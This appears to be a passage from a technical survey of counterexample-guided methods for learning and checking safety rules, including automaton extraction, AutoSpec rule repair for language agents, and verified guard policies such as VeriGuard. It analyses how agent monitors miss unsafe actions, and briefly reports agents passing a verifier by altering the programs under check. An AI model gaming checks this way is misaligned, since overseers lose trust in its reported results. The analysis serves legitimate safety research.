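Decision trees and control programs imitate actions, while *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts a rule that classifies sequences. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, updates its internal state (a list of numbers) after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. The paper uses the L* algorithm as the proposer. L*'s membership queries are easy to answer because each one only requires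 running the network on a single sequence.

Checking a complete automaton is harder, since nobody can run the network on every possible sequence. Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton with a rough map of the network, which groups its internal states into regions:

1. Start with a map that has a single region.
2. Explore the automaton and the map side by side, looking for a sequence on which they disagree.
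3. Run the network on that sequence. If the automaton is wrong, return the sequence to L* as a counterexample.
4. If the map is wrong, split one of its regions and return to step 2.
5. If they don't disagree anywhere, accept the automaton.

Every counterexample from this procedure is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network. Acceptance does not prove that the automaton matches the network, because the automaton and the map could both be wrong in the same way.

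The method did well on networks that had learned simple rules. For random rules that a ten-state automaton can express, it usually extracted an automaton with 10 or 11 states within 30 seconds, although one attempt produced 155 states. The automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences, including sequences of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which divides the network's internal state into a fixed grid, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks without finishing.

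Other networks had learned to recognize balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can recognize them at every depth of nesting, and each counterexample added one more level to the extracted automaton. It reached a depth of eight and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training sequences, but it misclassifies more deeply nested sequences. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached a depth of only two or three.

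The most useful result may be from an extraction that failed to produce a useful automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognize simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the extraction found strings with no @ sign that the network accepted, such as "25.net". Random sampling found no such errors. The extracted automaton had 134 states and nearly random accuracy. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

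The researchers could identify the strings as errors because they had written the definition of an email address that the network was supposed to learn. A counterexample in this loop shows only that the automaton and the network classify a string differently. The network had classified several of the other counterexamples correctly.

Extracting an automaton from a language model would be harder. The alphabets in these experiments had at most 38 symbols, while language models work with tens of thousands of tokens. Under L*'s query bound, learning a five-state automaton over 50,000 tokens could take about 1.25 million membership queries. L* also can't tolerate inconsistent answers, which a language agent's randomness could produce. Extracting rules about events, such as "read a secret file" or "send an email", would therefore be more practical, but someone first has to choose the events. Liu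 and colleagues avoid these difficulties by using language models as the proposer and a known pattern as the target.

### Requirements mined from a simulator

Engineers often inherit a controller whose requirements nobody wrote down, or wrote down only as vague goals such as "better fuel efficiency". Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, use CEGIS to recover precise ones. The user supplies a template in temporal logic, with blanks for the numbers. For a car with an automatic transmission, one template is

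□(speed < a) ∧ □(rpm < b)

or in words, the speed always stays below a and the engine speed always stays below b. The loop then finds the tightest values it can:

1. Run a few simulations and record the traces.
2. Find the smallest a and b that fit every trace.
3. Search for a pattern of throttle and brake inputs that breaks those limits.
4. If the search finds one, add its trace to the record and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

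Step 3 measures how close each run comes to a violation. For limits of 120 mph and 4,500 rpm, this measure is the smallest value that 120 − speed or 4,500 − rpm reaches during the run. The search changes the inputs to lower this value, and a negative value means the run violated a limit.

Jin and colleagues started with those limits as the requirement, and the simulated car broke both. The loop then mined limits of 155 mph and 4,858 rpm. This took 255 simulations and just over a minute with one search tool.

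The output is as short as the template, so it is easy to read, but it can be misleading if the search stops too early. In another template, the blank is the shortest time that the transmission stays in second gear. One search tool returned 1.79 seconds. A second tool, which the researchers had tuned for the problem, found a run in which the transmission stayed in second gear for only about a tenth of a second. An engineer who had only the first result would have overestimated the minimum time.

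There may also be several equally tight answers. In a third template, the car cannot reach 100 mph within a certain time while keeping the engine below a certain speed. When the user chose to tighten the time first, the loop found that the car can't reach 100 mph in under 12.2 seconds. Tightening the engine speed first showed that reaching 100 mph within 50 seconds takes about 3,278 rpm. The choice between these answers depends on what the user wants to know.

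### What the system does and what it should do

The mined limit of 155 mph appears to describe the car accurately, since the search found no run that exceeded it. But as a safety rule, it would be useless against the engineers' original problem. The loop loosened the limit until it fit every run it had found, including those that went 35 mph over the intended maximum, so a monitor enforcing it would still allow those speeds.

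Jin and colleagues suggest using mined requirements to check modifications to a controller. If a later version reaches 165 mph, it will exceed the mined limit of 155 mph, and the engineers can detect the change. The mined limit also gives them a specific figure to consider. They can accept 155 mph, or keep the limit of 120 mph and change the controller.

That decision takes knowledge that isn't in the traces. The very short stay in second gear came from a car shifting up from first to third, which could be ordinary acceleration. Jin and colleagues regarded a quick shift from first to second and back again as definitely undesirable, so they wrote a more specific template for it and found no run where it happened. They also applied the method to an industrial model of a diesel engine's air system. The model had more than 4,000 components, and the method found behavior that one of the designers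 confirmed was a bug.

The same approach could produce rules from a language agent's logs. If the busiest recorded session contains 12 refunds, the tightest limit that fits the logs is "at most 12 refunds in a session". The limit is readable, and an agent that keeps behaving as it did will never break it. But those 12 refunds might reflect a busy day or a successful fraud. Someone has to label that session safe or unsafe before the limit can serve as a safety rule.

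## Learning a language agent's safety rules from labeled traces

When people have labeled an agent's recorded sessions as safe or unsafe, the loop can learn what the agent should do, not only what it usually does. Ma and colleagues built AutoSpec to test this on language agents. AutoSpec starts from rules written by experts, finds the labeled sessions that those rules misclassify, and edits the rules to fit the labels better. The reported scores are high, but a recount of the errors shows that some of those scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

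### The rules it starts from

AutoSpec edits rules written in AgentSpec, the language of the bank-transfer example. Wang and colleagues gave each rule three parts. The trigger is the kind of event that the rule inspects, such as a transfer or a call to the Python interpreter. The check is a list of predicates, and the rule applies only if all of them hold. The enforcement is the response: stop the agent, ask the user, have the language model reconsider, or run a prepared action. In simplified notation, this rule keeps a household robot from pouring water onto a laptop:

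```
trigger: pour
check:   not is_into_wettable_object
enforce: stop
```

The predicate is a Python function with a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants, so the rule blocks pouring onto anything else. The rule includes only the predicate's name, so readers have to open the function to see the list.

Wang and colleagues wrote 25 such rules for a coding agent and tested them on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs. In two categories, none of the agent's 58 programs contained the fault the benchmark had asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91% of the rest. After inspecting the 333 flagged programs, the researchers let 58 of them continue as harmless, including all 24 in a category called "unsafe deserialization", so a program from a risky category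 is not always unsafe.

Twelve rules for a household robot covered 250 hazardous tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. With the rules on, the robot completed none of the hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the predicates took one to three milliseconds, while a typical run lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

The researchers wrote the coding rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. A company's agent will encounter risks that nobody has described, and its tools and tasks will change. Ma and colleagues therefore intend AutoSpec to be used regularly to maintain the rules, using labels that accumulate as people approve or reject the agent's actions.

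### Inductive logic programming

To find predicates that could fix a rule, AutoSpec uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that outputs a set of logical rules. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes its inputs as background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The learner searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

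In one of their examples, the background knowledge records four people's jobs and whether they enjoy Lego. Alice is happy, and the other three are not. Alice is also the only one who both builds Lego for a living and enjoys it, so the learner can return this rule:

`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)`

or in words, anyone who is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego is happy. The rule is readable and took only four examples to learn, which is useful when every example needs a human label. Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, compared the method with neural networks and counted convenient specification among its advantages. But four examples can't show whether the rule is true of anyone else.

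AutoSpec uses a solver called ILASP. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, explain that the user first declares which predicates may appear in a rule and how they may combine. This fixes a finite set of possible rules, and the solver looks for the shortest program built from them that fits the examples. If some labels may be wrong, the user can attach a penalty to each example, and the solver then minimizes

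length of the program + total penalty of the examples it gets wrong

If a suspicious trace has a penalty of 3 and fitting it would take four more conditions, the solver leaves it misclassified, because the extra conditions would add a larger penalty.

As Ma and colleagues describe it, AutoSpec has a stricter requirement, that a combination of predicates must hold on every positive example and on no negative one. A mislabeled trace can therefore force the solver to return a longer combination or prevent it from finding one.

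### One round of the loop

AutoSpec does not let the solver write the rules. The solver only nominates predicates, and a separate step turns them into edits:

1. Run the current rules on every labeled trace. If any rule fires on any event, the trace counts as blocked. Collect the false positives and false negatives.
2. Give the solver the false negatives as positive examples and the false positives as negative examples. Ask for the smallest combination of predicates that separates them.
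3. Turn the nominated predicates into edits, and combine the edits into candidate rule sets.
4. Score every candidate on all the labeled traces and keep the best one.
5. Stop if the score reaches a target, if no candidate improves it, or if the loop has reached its limit on rounds. Otherwise, return to step 1.

There are four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Change to the rules | Mistakes it can fix |
|---|---|---|
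| Add a condition | Another predicate must hold | False positives |
| Add an exception | Another predicate must not hold | False positives |
| Relax | Drop one condition | False negatives |
| Add a branch | Put a new rule beside the old one | False negatives |

The first round on the email rule added an exception, and the second added a new branch. The triggers stay fixed because the guarded tool determines them.

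Step 4 is necessary because the solver is given only the current mistakes. A predicate that separates those mistakes may also hold on safe traces that the rules already handle correctly, and adding it could block those traces.

The score is called F1. It combines precision, the share of blocked traces that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe traces that the rules block:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

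F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of unsafe traces blocked, FP is the number of false positives, and FN is the number of false negatives. The formula gives missed attacks and needless interruptions equal weight. When two candidates have the same F1, AutoSpec keeps the one with higher precision, which favors fewer interruptions. A company more worried about missed attacks might prefer the one with higher recall.

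Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with 10 unsafe and 15 safe scripts. The first rule blocks every script that makes a network call. In round 1, AutoSpec finds nine safe package-manager scripts among the blocked ones and adds an exception for package managers, which raises precision to 0.75. In round 2, it finds one unsafe script that the rule misses. This script sends credentials out through a separate process, so the network-call predicate doesn't detect it. AutoSpec adds a branch for it:

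`block if (net_call and not is_pkg_mgr) or (reads_cred and ext_host)`

The final rule is short, and each part has a traceable reason, but it blocks some safe scripts. If the rule caught nine of the ten unsafe scripts after round 1, its precision of 0.75 means it also blocked three safe ones. Adding a branch can't unblock a script, so the final rule still blocks those three, which gives it an F1 of 0.87.

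### The benchmark results

The main test uses 191 traces from a coding agent and 100 from a simulated household robot. The 91 unsafe coding traces come from RedCode-Exec, with at most four from each category. The robot traces come from SafeAgentBench, and 52 of them are unsafe, with hazards such as carrying liquids near electronics and handling fragile objects with too much force. Each domain has 16 to 24 predicates.

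Ma and colleagues compared AutoSpec with the expert rules it starts from, a language model that classified traces after seeing five examples of each kind, and two weaker searches. One search ranks predicates by how many traces they cover instead of using the logic solver, and the other tries random edits. According to the paper, each method that edits rules learned from one set of traces, and the table gives its results on another:

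| Domain | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| Code | Language model | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0 | 12 |
| Code | Loop without logic solver | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 |
| Code | Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 32 | 1 |
| Code | AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
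| Robot | Expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Robot | Language model | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 |
| Robot | Loop without logic solver | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 | 26 |
| Robot | Random edits | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Robot | AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

The expert rules for coding blocked too much, while those for robots missed two thirds of the unsafe traces. AutoSpec improved both sets, which suggests that the loop can correct rules that are either too strict or too lenient.

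To find out which parts of AutoSpec mattered, Ma and colleagues removed them one at a time. These runs started from a rule that never fires, and their scores are for the same traces that the loop learned from:

| Version, on code traces | F1 | Rounds | Candidates tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoSpec | 0.98 | 4 | 319 |
| No logic solver | 0.20 | 2 | 197 |
| No combined edits | 0.72 | 10 | 300 |
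| No special search for new branches | 0.97 | 6 | 677 |

Without the solver, the loop found no useful edit after the second round and stopped. Removing the solver made a smaller difference on the robot traces, where F1 fell from 0.933 to 0.758. The solver added little time, since the longest full run took 20 seconds on a laptop.

The comparison shows that the solver beats one simple ranking method, but not that the task needs logic programming. With 24 predicates, there are only 17,344 conjunctions of up to three conditions, counting negated ones. A laptop could score them all on 191 short traces in seconds and then assemble a rule from the best. Older rule learners such as RIPPER, which Ma and colleagues mention but did not test, might also do well. Ma and colleagues chose logic programming over decision trees because they wanted small, traceable edits to existing rules. That is a good reason,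 but it doesn't show that logic programming is more accurate.

The first round alone raised F1 from 0 to 0.815 on the code traces. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the predicates were already highly discriminating. Much of the result may therefore be due to whoever wrote the predicates.

### Recounting the errors

The table's figures imply that the robot domain had 52 unsafe traces. The expert rules missed 35 unsafe traces and had a recall of 0.327, which is possible only if they caught 17. The other four robot rows also imply a total of 52.

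But 52 is the number of unsafe traces in the whole robot dataset. If the table covers all of them, no separate unsafe traces were left for the loop to learn from, so the test and learning traces must overlap. AutoSpec's F1 of 0.933 also matches the score Ma and colleagues report elsewhere for the traces it learned from. Cross-validation, which tests on every trace once, could explain the count of 52. However, they describe a single split, and under cross-validation the matching score would be a coincidence. The safest reading is that 0.933 measures how well the rules fit the traces AutoSpec learned from.

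The code rows have a different problem, an inconsistent number of unsafe traces. The first four rows each imply 38, but AutoSpec's implies 48, because it lists two false positives, no false negatives and a precision of 0.960. With 38 unsafe traces, AutoSpec's precision would be 0.950 and its F1 would be 0.974 instead of 0.980, which is a small difference. But the mismatch may mean that AutoSpec was tested on different traces from its competitors. Its reported F1 also again matches its score on the traces it learned from.

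The explanation for the weakest code result is also inconsistent. The loop without the solver ended at 0.480, below the expert rules it started from. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but the precision and recall they give for the learning traces, 1.0 and 0.316, are identical to those in the test table, which would mean the loop did equally badly on both sets. The loop also never accepts an edit that lowers the score on the learning traces, so it could have ended at 0.480 there only if the expert rules had scored 0.480 or less on those traces.

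The expert robot rules are also surprisingly weak. Ma and colleagues describe them as the AgentSpec rules for the domain, but the rules caught only 17 of 52 unsafe traces. Wang and colleagues' rules stopped every hazardous task from the same benchmark. The two tests used different measures and may also have differed in their agents, tasks and definitions of "unsafe". Still, stronger starting rules would have left AutoSpec less room for improvement.

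A separate test provides better evidence. Ma and colleagues randomly set aside 30% of the traces, learned rules from the other 70%, and then scored them on both parts:

| Domain | F1 on the 70% used for learning | F1 on the 30% set aside | Precision on the 30% | Recall on the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Robot | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

These scores are lower, but still well above the expert rules' scores in the main table. The robot score is below the language model's 0.881, although the two were measured on different traces, so AutoSpec's advantage over a language model in that domain is unproven.

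The test sets were small. The code figures best fit a set with 24 unsafe traces, of which the rules caught 22. Rules that miss one unsafe trace in five would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The robot figures best fit a set in which the rules caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and blocked 4 of 12 safe ones, or a third.

The split was also easy. The code traces come in groups of up to four from the same risk category, so almost every test trace was closely related to one used for learning. The result shows that the rules transfer to new cases of familiar risks. Holding out whole categories would test whether they transfer to new risks.

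### Safe code written to avoid the predicates

Ma and colleagues generated the 100 safe code traces with GPT-5.1-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, rather than collecting them from ordinary use. They prompted it to perform harmless operations that resembled the unsafe categories but did not trigger the security predicates.

If the model had followed those instructions perfectly, no security predicate would hold on any safe trace. Separating the traces would then have been trivial, because a rule that blocks whenever a predicate holds would have no false positives. The model evidently did not follow them perfectly, because the expert rules blocked 31 safe traces in the main test. Ma and colleagues also regard the harmless counterparts as a deliberate stress test for false positives, and these are probably harder than safe traces on unrelated subjects. But the instructions conflict with that aim,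 because a good test for false positives needs safe traces that do trigger the predicates, such as a script that deletes a folder because the user asked for it.

The two groups also come from different sources: the unsafe traces are from a published benchmark, while the safe ones are a model's imitation of harmless work. A predicate could separate them by detecting a habit of the model. Neither problem means the learned rules are bad, but we can't tell from the code scores how often the rules would interrupt a real programmer. Logs of real work, labeled by people who hadn't seen the predicates, would be a better test.

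### Conditions from two different steps

The network-call example has a flaw that matters for real rules. To show how the solver picks predicates, Ma and colleagues give it one missed leak and two wrongly blocked scripts:

| Trace | Network call | Reads a credential | Contacts an outside host | Package manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed leak | no | yes | yes | no |
| Safe script 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
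| Safe script 2 | yes | no | no | yes |

The solver returns "reads a credential and contacts an outside host". The method requires the smallest rule that separates the traces, and this rule isn't the smallest because either predicate alone would separate them. A larger problem is that the two predicates hold at different steps in this trace, while Ma and colleagues specify that the predicates in a branch must hold together on one event.

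If the one-event requirement applies, the new branch never fires on the leak that prompted it. If any event in the trace can satisfy each condition, the branch catches the leak, but it also blocks a session that contacts a host first and reads a credential later. The two readings rarely differ for the code traces, which average 1.4 events, because one script usually performs all the steps. They could differ more often for the robot, whose traces average about five events.

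A predicate about earlier events would avoid this problem. AgentSpec allows such predicates because its predicate functions can receive the whole trace so far. Ma and colleagues suggest the same solution and leave temporal operators to future work.

Other monitors handle several steps directly. *VIGIL* ties a rule to the particular item it concerns, so a rule such as "validate before use" requires the agent to validate the same file it is about to use. For the credential rule, this could distinguish sending out the credential from reading it and then sending out something unrelated. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) connects an agent to several kinds of monitor at once, so a company could run simple rules alongside temporal ones. It also distinguishes actions that a monitor rejected from those that took effect. Because a blocked upload doesn't leak anything, anyone labeling traces from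 an agent that already has rules needs to know which actions were blocked.

The scoring also doesn't detect when a rule fires at the wrong point in an unsafe trace. The labels apply to whole traces, and a rule gets credit for an unsafe trace if it fires on any event in it. Suppose a robot finds a mug, fills it, finds a laptop and pours the liquid onto the laptop. A rule that fires on "find mug" counts as correct, although finding a mug is harmless. A rule that fires on a step after the pour also counts as correct, although that is too late to keep the laptop dry.

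### What agreement with the labels leaves open

AutoSpec can stop before its rules match every label. On the code traces, the loop stops when F1 reaches 0.95. People labeled 91 of these traces unsafe, so a rule set with no false positives could reach that target while allowing eight of them.

This leniency means that a few wrong labels won't make the loop fail, and the rules don't need a special case for every odd trace. But a company that wants certain actions to be impossible should check those cases separately and reject any rule set that allows one of them.

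F1 also depends on how common unsafe traces are, and about half the traces in this benchmark are unsafe. In the main table, AutoSpec's robot rules blocked 4 of 48 safe traces, or about 8%. Suppose a robot using them runs 1,000 sessions and only one is unsafe. The rules would probably stop that one, but at that rate they would also interrupt about 83 safe sessions. The same rules' precision would fall from 0.925 to about 0.01. People who face that many false alarms may start approving everything.

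### Mistakes that no edit can fix

Ma and colleagues argue that the traces the final rules still get wrong show where a new predicate would help. That is true when the vocabulary is the obstacle, but a mistake can also remain because the search stopped too soon or because a label is wrong. The robot run stopped at its limit of five rounds, and F1 rose from 0.885 to 0.933 in the last one, so more rounds might have fixed some of the seven remaining errors without new predicates.

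Comparing predicate values can reveal a missing predicate without running the solver again. AutoSpec's rules judge one event at a time, so if every event in an unsafe trace has the same predicate values as an event in some safe trace, any rule that blocks the unsafe trace also blocks at least one safe trace. For example, a credential leak may take two steps, reading the credential and then contacting an outside host. If one safe session reads a credential and another contacts an outside host, no such rule can block the leak without also blocking one of those sessions.

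The traces show where two cases look alike, but not which difference between them matters, so a reviewer still has to decide what to do. The reviewer might add a predicate for past events, accept the error, or conclude that one of the labels is wrong.

### Learning an agent's states without safety labels

Some of this work might be automatic. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, propose a way to learn from traces which distinctions are worth making, without asking anyone to label them. Their method builds on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, so it improves a simplified model of the agent instead of a rule:

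1. At each tool call, record the tool and selected variables, such as how many files the agent has written or whether its tests have passed.
2. Build a decision tree that sorts these snapshots into groups, and treat each group as one state.
3. Count how often each tool leads from one state to another. This produces a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action.
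4. Use a model checker to calculate bounds, such as the lowest probability of failure under any way of choosing tools.
5. If the model violates a requirement, look for the offending path in the recorded traces. If it never occurred, the model has probably merged situations that should be separate, so split a state and return to step 3.

The tree splits on the predicates that best predict which tool the agent will use next. Suppose the agent commits its code in four snapshots and runs tests in four others, so the uncertainty about its next action is one bit. If "tests passed" is true in the four commit snapshots and false in the others, splitting on it removes all the uncertainty, an information gain of one bit.

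This standard needs no labels, but it can miss predicates that matter for safety. If an agent would send an email whether or not the recipient works at the company, "the recipient is an outsider" has zero information gain. That gives no basis for adding the predicate to the tree, even if it separates every leak from every harmless message. AutoSpec's solver could find it from a few labeled mistakes if the vocabulary included it.

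The prototype builds the tree and the model and calculates the probabilities, but Koohestani and colleagues have not yet implemented the refinement in step 5. The prototype flags a trace as anomalous when the model gives it an unusually low probability. They tested it on 1,000 randomly generated traces of file operations and 1,000 traces with deliberate anomalies, such as extreme lengths or lopsided mixes of reading and writing. It detected both kinds, but it raised many false alarms about the mix of reading and writing. They attribute the false alarms to states that merge too many different situations, which refinement is supposed to fix.

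Even with refinement, a low probability would only mean that a run is unusual. If an agent leaks a file every day, the leak looks normal, while a legitimate emergency repair might look suspicious. Koohestani and colleagues also note that verifying the model gives no guarantee about behavior missing from the traces. Developers still have to choose which variables to record and how to define success and failure, for example that a coding task succeeds when the tests have passed and the agent has committed the change.

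## Language models as rule writers

AutoSpec can only combine the predicates and edits that its developers gave it. A language model can write a rule directly, as a pattern, a function or a sentence, and can draw on what it learned in training about passwords, refunds or chess. But it can also write a rule that looks reasonable and is wrong. How often such a rule goes uncaught depends on the checker, and recent experiments range from those with a procedure that catches every error to those with no checker.

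### Learning patterns from an exact checker

Liu and colleagues gave language models the most favorable conditions. The models had to work out a hidden regular expression, a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `[0-9]+#` matches one or more digits followed by a # sign. A program can decide whether two regular expressions match exactly the same strings, so this checker never accepts a wrong answer and can always produce a counterexample to one.

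The checker converts the candidate and the target into automata and builds two more from them. One accepts the strings that only the target matches, and the other accepts those that only the candidate matches. Any path from the start state to an accepting state in either of these two spells out a counterexample. If neither has such a path, the candidate matches exactly the same strings as the target.

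Many of these paths expose the same mistake. If the target is `[0-9]+#` and the model proposes `[0-9]#`, then all 100 strings of two digits followed by `#`, such as `27#` and `90#`, are counterexamples. The checker therefore groups characters that lead from one state to the same next state and returns the clustered counterexample `[0-9][0-9]#`, which represents all 100 strings.

A run began with at most eight labeled strings and lasted up to 12 rounds, with up to 250 counterexamples in each. In the full version, the model also explained each pattern briefly and reflected on that explanation when new counterexamples arrived. A repair loop gave it up to three tries to fix a pattern that had invalid syntax or contradicted earlier examples. For comparison, the same model, gpt-oss-120b, learned from up to 3,000 randomly chosen strings. These are the success rates on the patterns with the most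 deeply nested repetition:

| Pattern language | Random examples | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (three letters, basic operators) | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended (closer to real use) | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

Counterexamples alone produced more than half of the improvement in both languages, even though there could be just as many random examples. Clustering raised the full version's success from 52.4% to 76.2% on the second-hardest group of simple patterns. Removing the repair loop lowered that to 66.7%, while removing reflection made no difference. On the hardest extended patterns, the loop did better without reflection, though the gap seems to come from only two patterns. Asking for ten candidates and keeping the best was no better than asking for one.

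The choice of model mattered at least as much. On the same second-hardest group, with one run for each of 21 patterns, the results were:

| Model | Random examples | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 75.0% | 85.7% |

GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, did about as well from random examples as gpt-oss-120b did with the whole loop. Counterexamples still improved its results, and on the hardest simple patterns it reached 85.7%, compared with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b. But the checker could be exact only because the researchers already had the pattern the models had to find.

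### Passing 24 test strings

*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) also used regular expressions, but with a weaker checker. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote a regular expression from an English description of each pattern, and the checker tested it on 24 strings, half of which should match. After a failure, the model received up to two strings that its expression had wrongly rejected and two that it had wrongly accepted.

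Given counterexamples, the model solved 27 of 30 tasks within four turns. It solved eight when it was only asked to correct itself, seven when it was told only how many tests had failed, and five on the first try. The counterexamples clearly helped, but the comparison exaggerates how much. They came from the same 24 strings used to test the model's answers, so by the fourth turn it could have seen the answers to half the test, while the other kinds of feedback revealed none.

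The model solved all 30 tasks when given seven turns. The researchers then tested each accepted pattern on up to 320 more strings chosen to resemble likely mistakes, such as a required word repeated or with extra characters around it. The model had two chances to repair any faults these tests found, but seven of the 30 patterns still failed. Typical faults were wildcards that matched too much and patterns that accepted an empty string.

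In one repair, the description was "Contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral", and the model's pattern allowed other text around "dog". After the extra tests, the model changed the pattern to `dog|[A-Za-z0-9_]`, which rejects "hotdog", although most readers would say that "hotdog" contains "dog". The reference pattern evidently rejects "hotdog" too, so the loop made the model follow the reference instead of the description.

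*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) uses a similar loop to write programs that guide a planner. It saves time by stopping each candidate's test at the first counterexample. But it checks the required property only on a set of training tasks, so here too an accepted program may violate the property on other tasks.

### Games that reject illegal moves

No reference pattern is necessary if the environment itself judges each action. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, took advantage of this to keep a language model from making illegal moves in games. In one chess competition, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had that same model write a filter for each of 145 text games, after removing any list of legal moves from the game's text. The filter has two Python functions, one that proposes a move and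 one that decides whether a given move is legal. The model improves them in rounds:

1. Run the code in ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps, stopping if it makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. Collect up to five failures, with the game's error messages.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the code. If the legality function approved the illegal move, the model revises both functions. If it rejected the move, the model revises only the function that proposes moves.
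4. Keep the new version alongside the old ones, and pick one to refine next. The choice favors versions that make few illegal moves but sometimes tries others.
5. Stop when every move is legal or time runs out.

This took 14.5 rounds on average and 64 for chess. In fresh test runs, every move was legal in all 145 games.

The filters did less well in actual play, when the language model chose the moves and the code only checked them. Some illegal moves remained in 7 of 16 one-player games. In the Fifteen Puzzle, for example, 3.4% of moves were illegal, down from 15.3% without the filter. Another version, in which code chose every move, made no illegal moves in any of the 16 games. The filters probably did worse because the rounds mostly tested the legality function on moves from its partner function, and the language model tried different ones.

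The method pays even less attention to the opposite mistake, rejecting a legal move. Neither revision in step 3 covers this case, so a filter could become too strict without losing points. This can't have been a serious problem here, since the filter raised the model's average score on the one-player games from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A filter can learn which moves are legal much more easily than which actions are safe. A game has complete rules and checks every move against them immediately, and an illegal move in a test run does no harm. By contrast, uploading a customer list to a public website produces the same success message as uploading a brochure. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about software security. A memory error can reveal itself by crashing a program, but one user reading another's records is an error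 only if a policy forbids it. More test runs would teach a filter which actions the environment refuses, but not which of the accepted ones are harmful.

### Proving what the model wrote down

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the specification as well as the rule. Starting from a request in plain language and a description of the agent, the model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and formal conditions that the function has to meet. It asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. Next it writes tests and revises the function until they pass. Finally, a proof tool called Nagini tries to prove

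{precondition} policy function {postcondition}

or in words, if the precondition holds when the function starts, the postcondition holds when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

Suppose the request is that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. The function might take a list of addresses, and the postcondition might be that the function returns "allow" only if every address belongs to the company. The proof then covers every possible list.

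Nagini's proof does not show that the postcondition matches what the user intended. If the model had written a condition that covered only the first address, Nagini could have proved that too. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions by hand.

The proof also doesn't show that the list is correct. When the agent is running, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. In an example from the system's own prompt, the text asks for an email to alex@example.com and to "Dona Jhonson", with no address for the second person, but the extracted list contains dona@example.com. If the email goes to a private account instead, the proved function has approved an address that the agent never used.

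Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks against agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51.9% of attacks succeeded without a defense, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. None succeeded either when a language model judged each action against the policy, with no code or proof, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks under that judge, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one by one, the attack success rate fell to zero before the proof stage, so this benchmark can't show what the proof contributes.

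A second benchmark reveals more about the unproved steps. It tests whether web agents enforce rules about what each user may do. VeriGuard's accuracy was between 95.1% and 97.2%, depending on the model, and in most of the errors it blocked a permitted action. If the functions had passed their proofs, these errors must have come from the conditions, the extracted arguments or the benchmark's labels.

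Letting the model write the specification creates another problem. After a failed proof in VeriGuard, the model may revise either the function or the conditions, and weakening the conditions can be the easier way to pass. *SEVerA* (2026) similarly reports that, without firm constraints, agents that had to get programs through the Dafny verifier raised their success rate by changing the programs they were supposed to verify.

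Vatsa and colleagues avoid this by setting the target before the model starts writing the policy. AutoCedar produces access-control policies in Cedar, a language in which a solver can compare policies exactly. The model first breaks the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves them one at a time. The system computes the target from the approved conditions. The model then writes the full policy, using counterexamples from the solver, and cannot change the target to make the policy pass.

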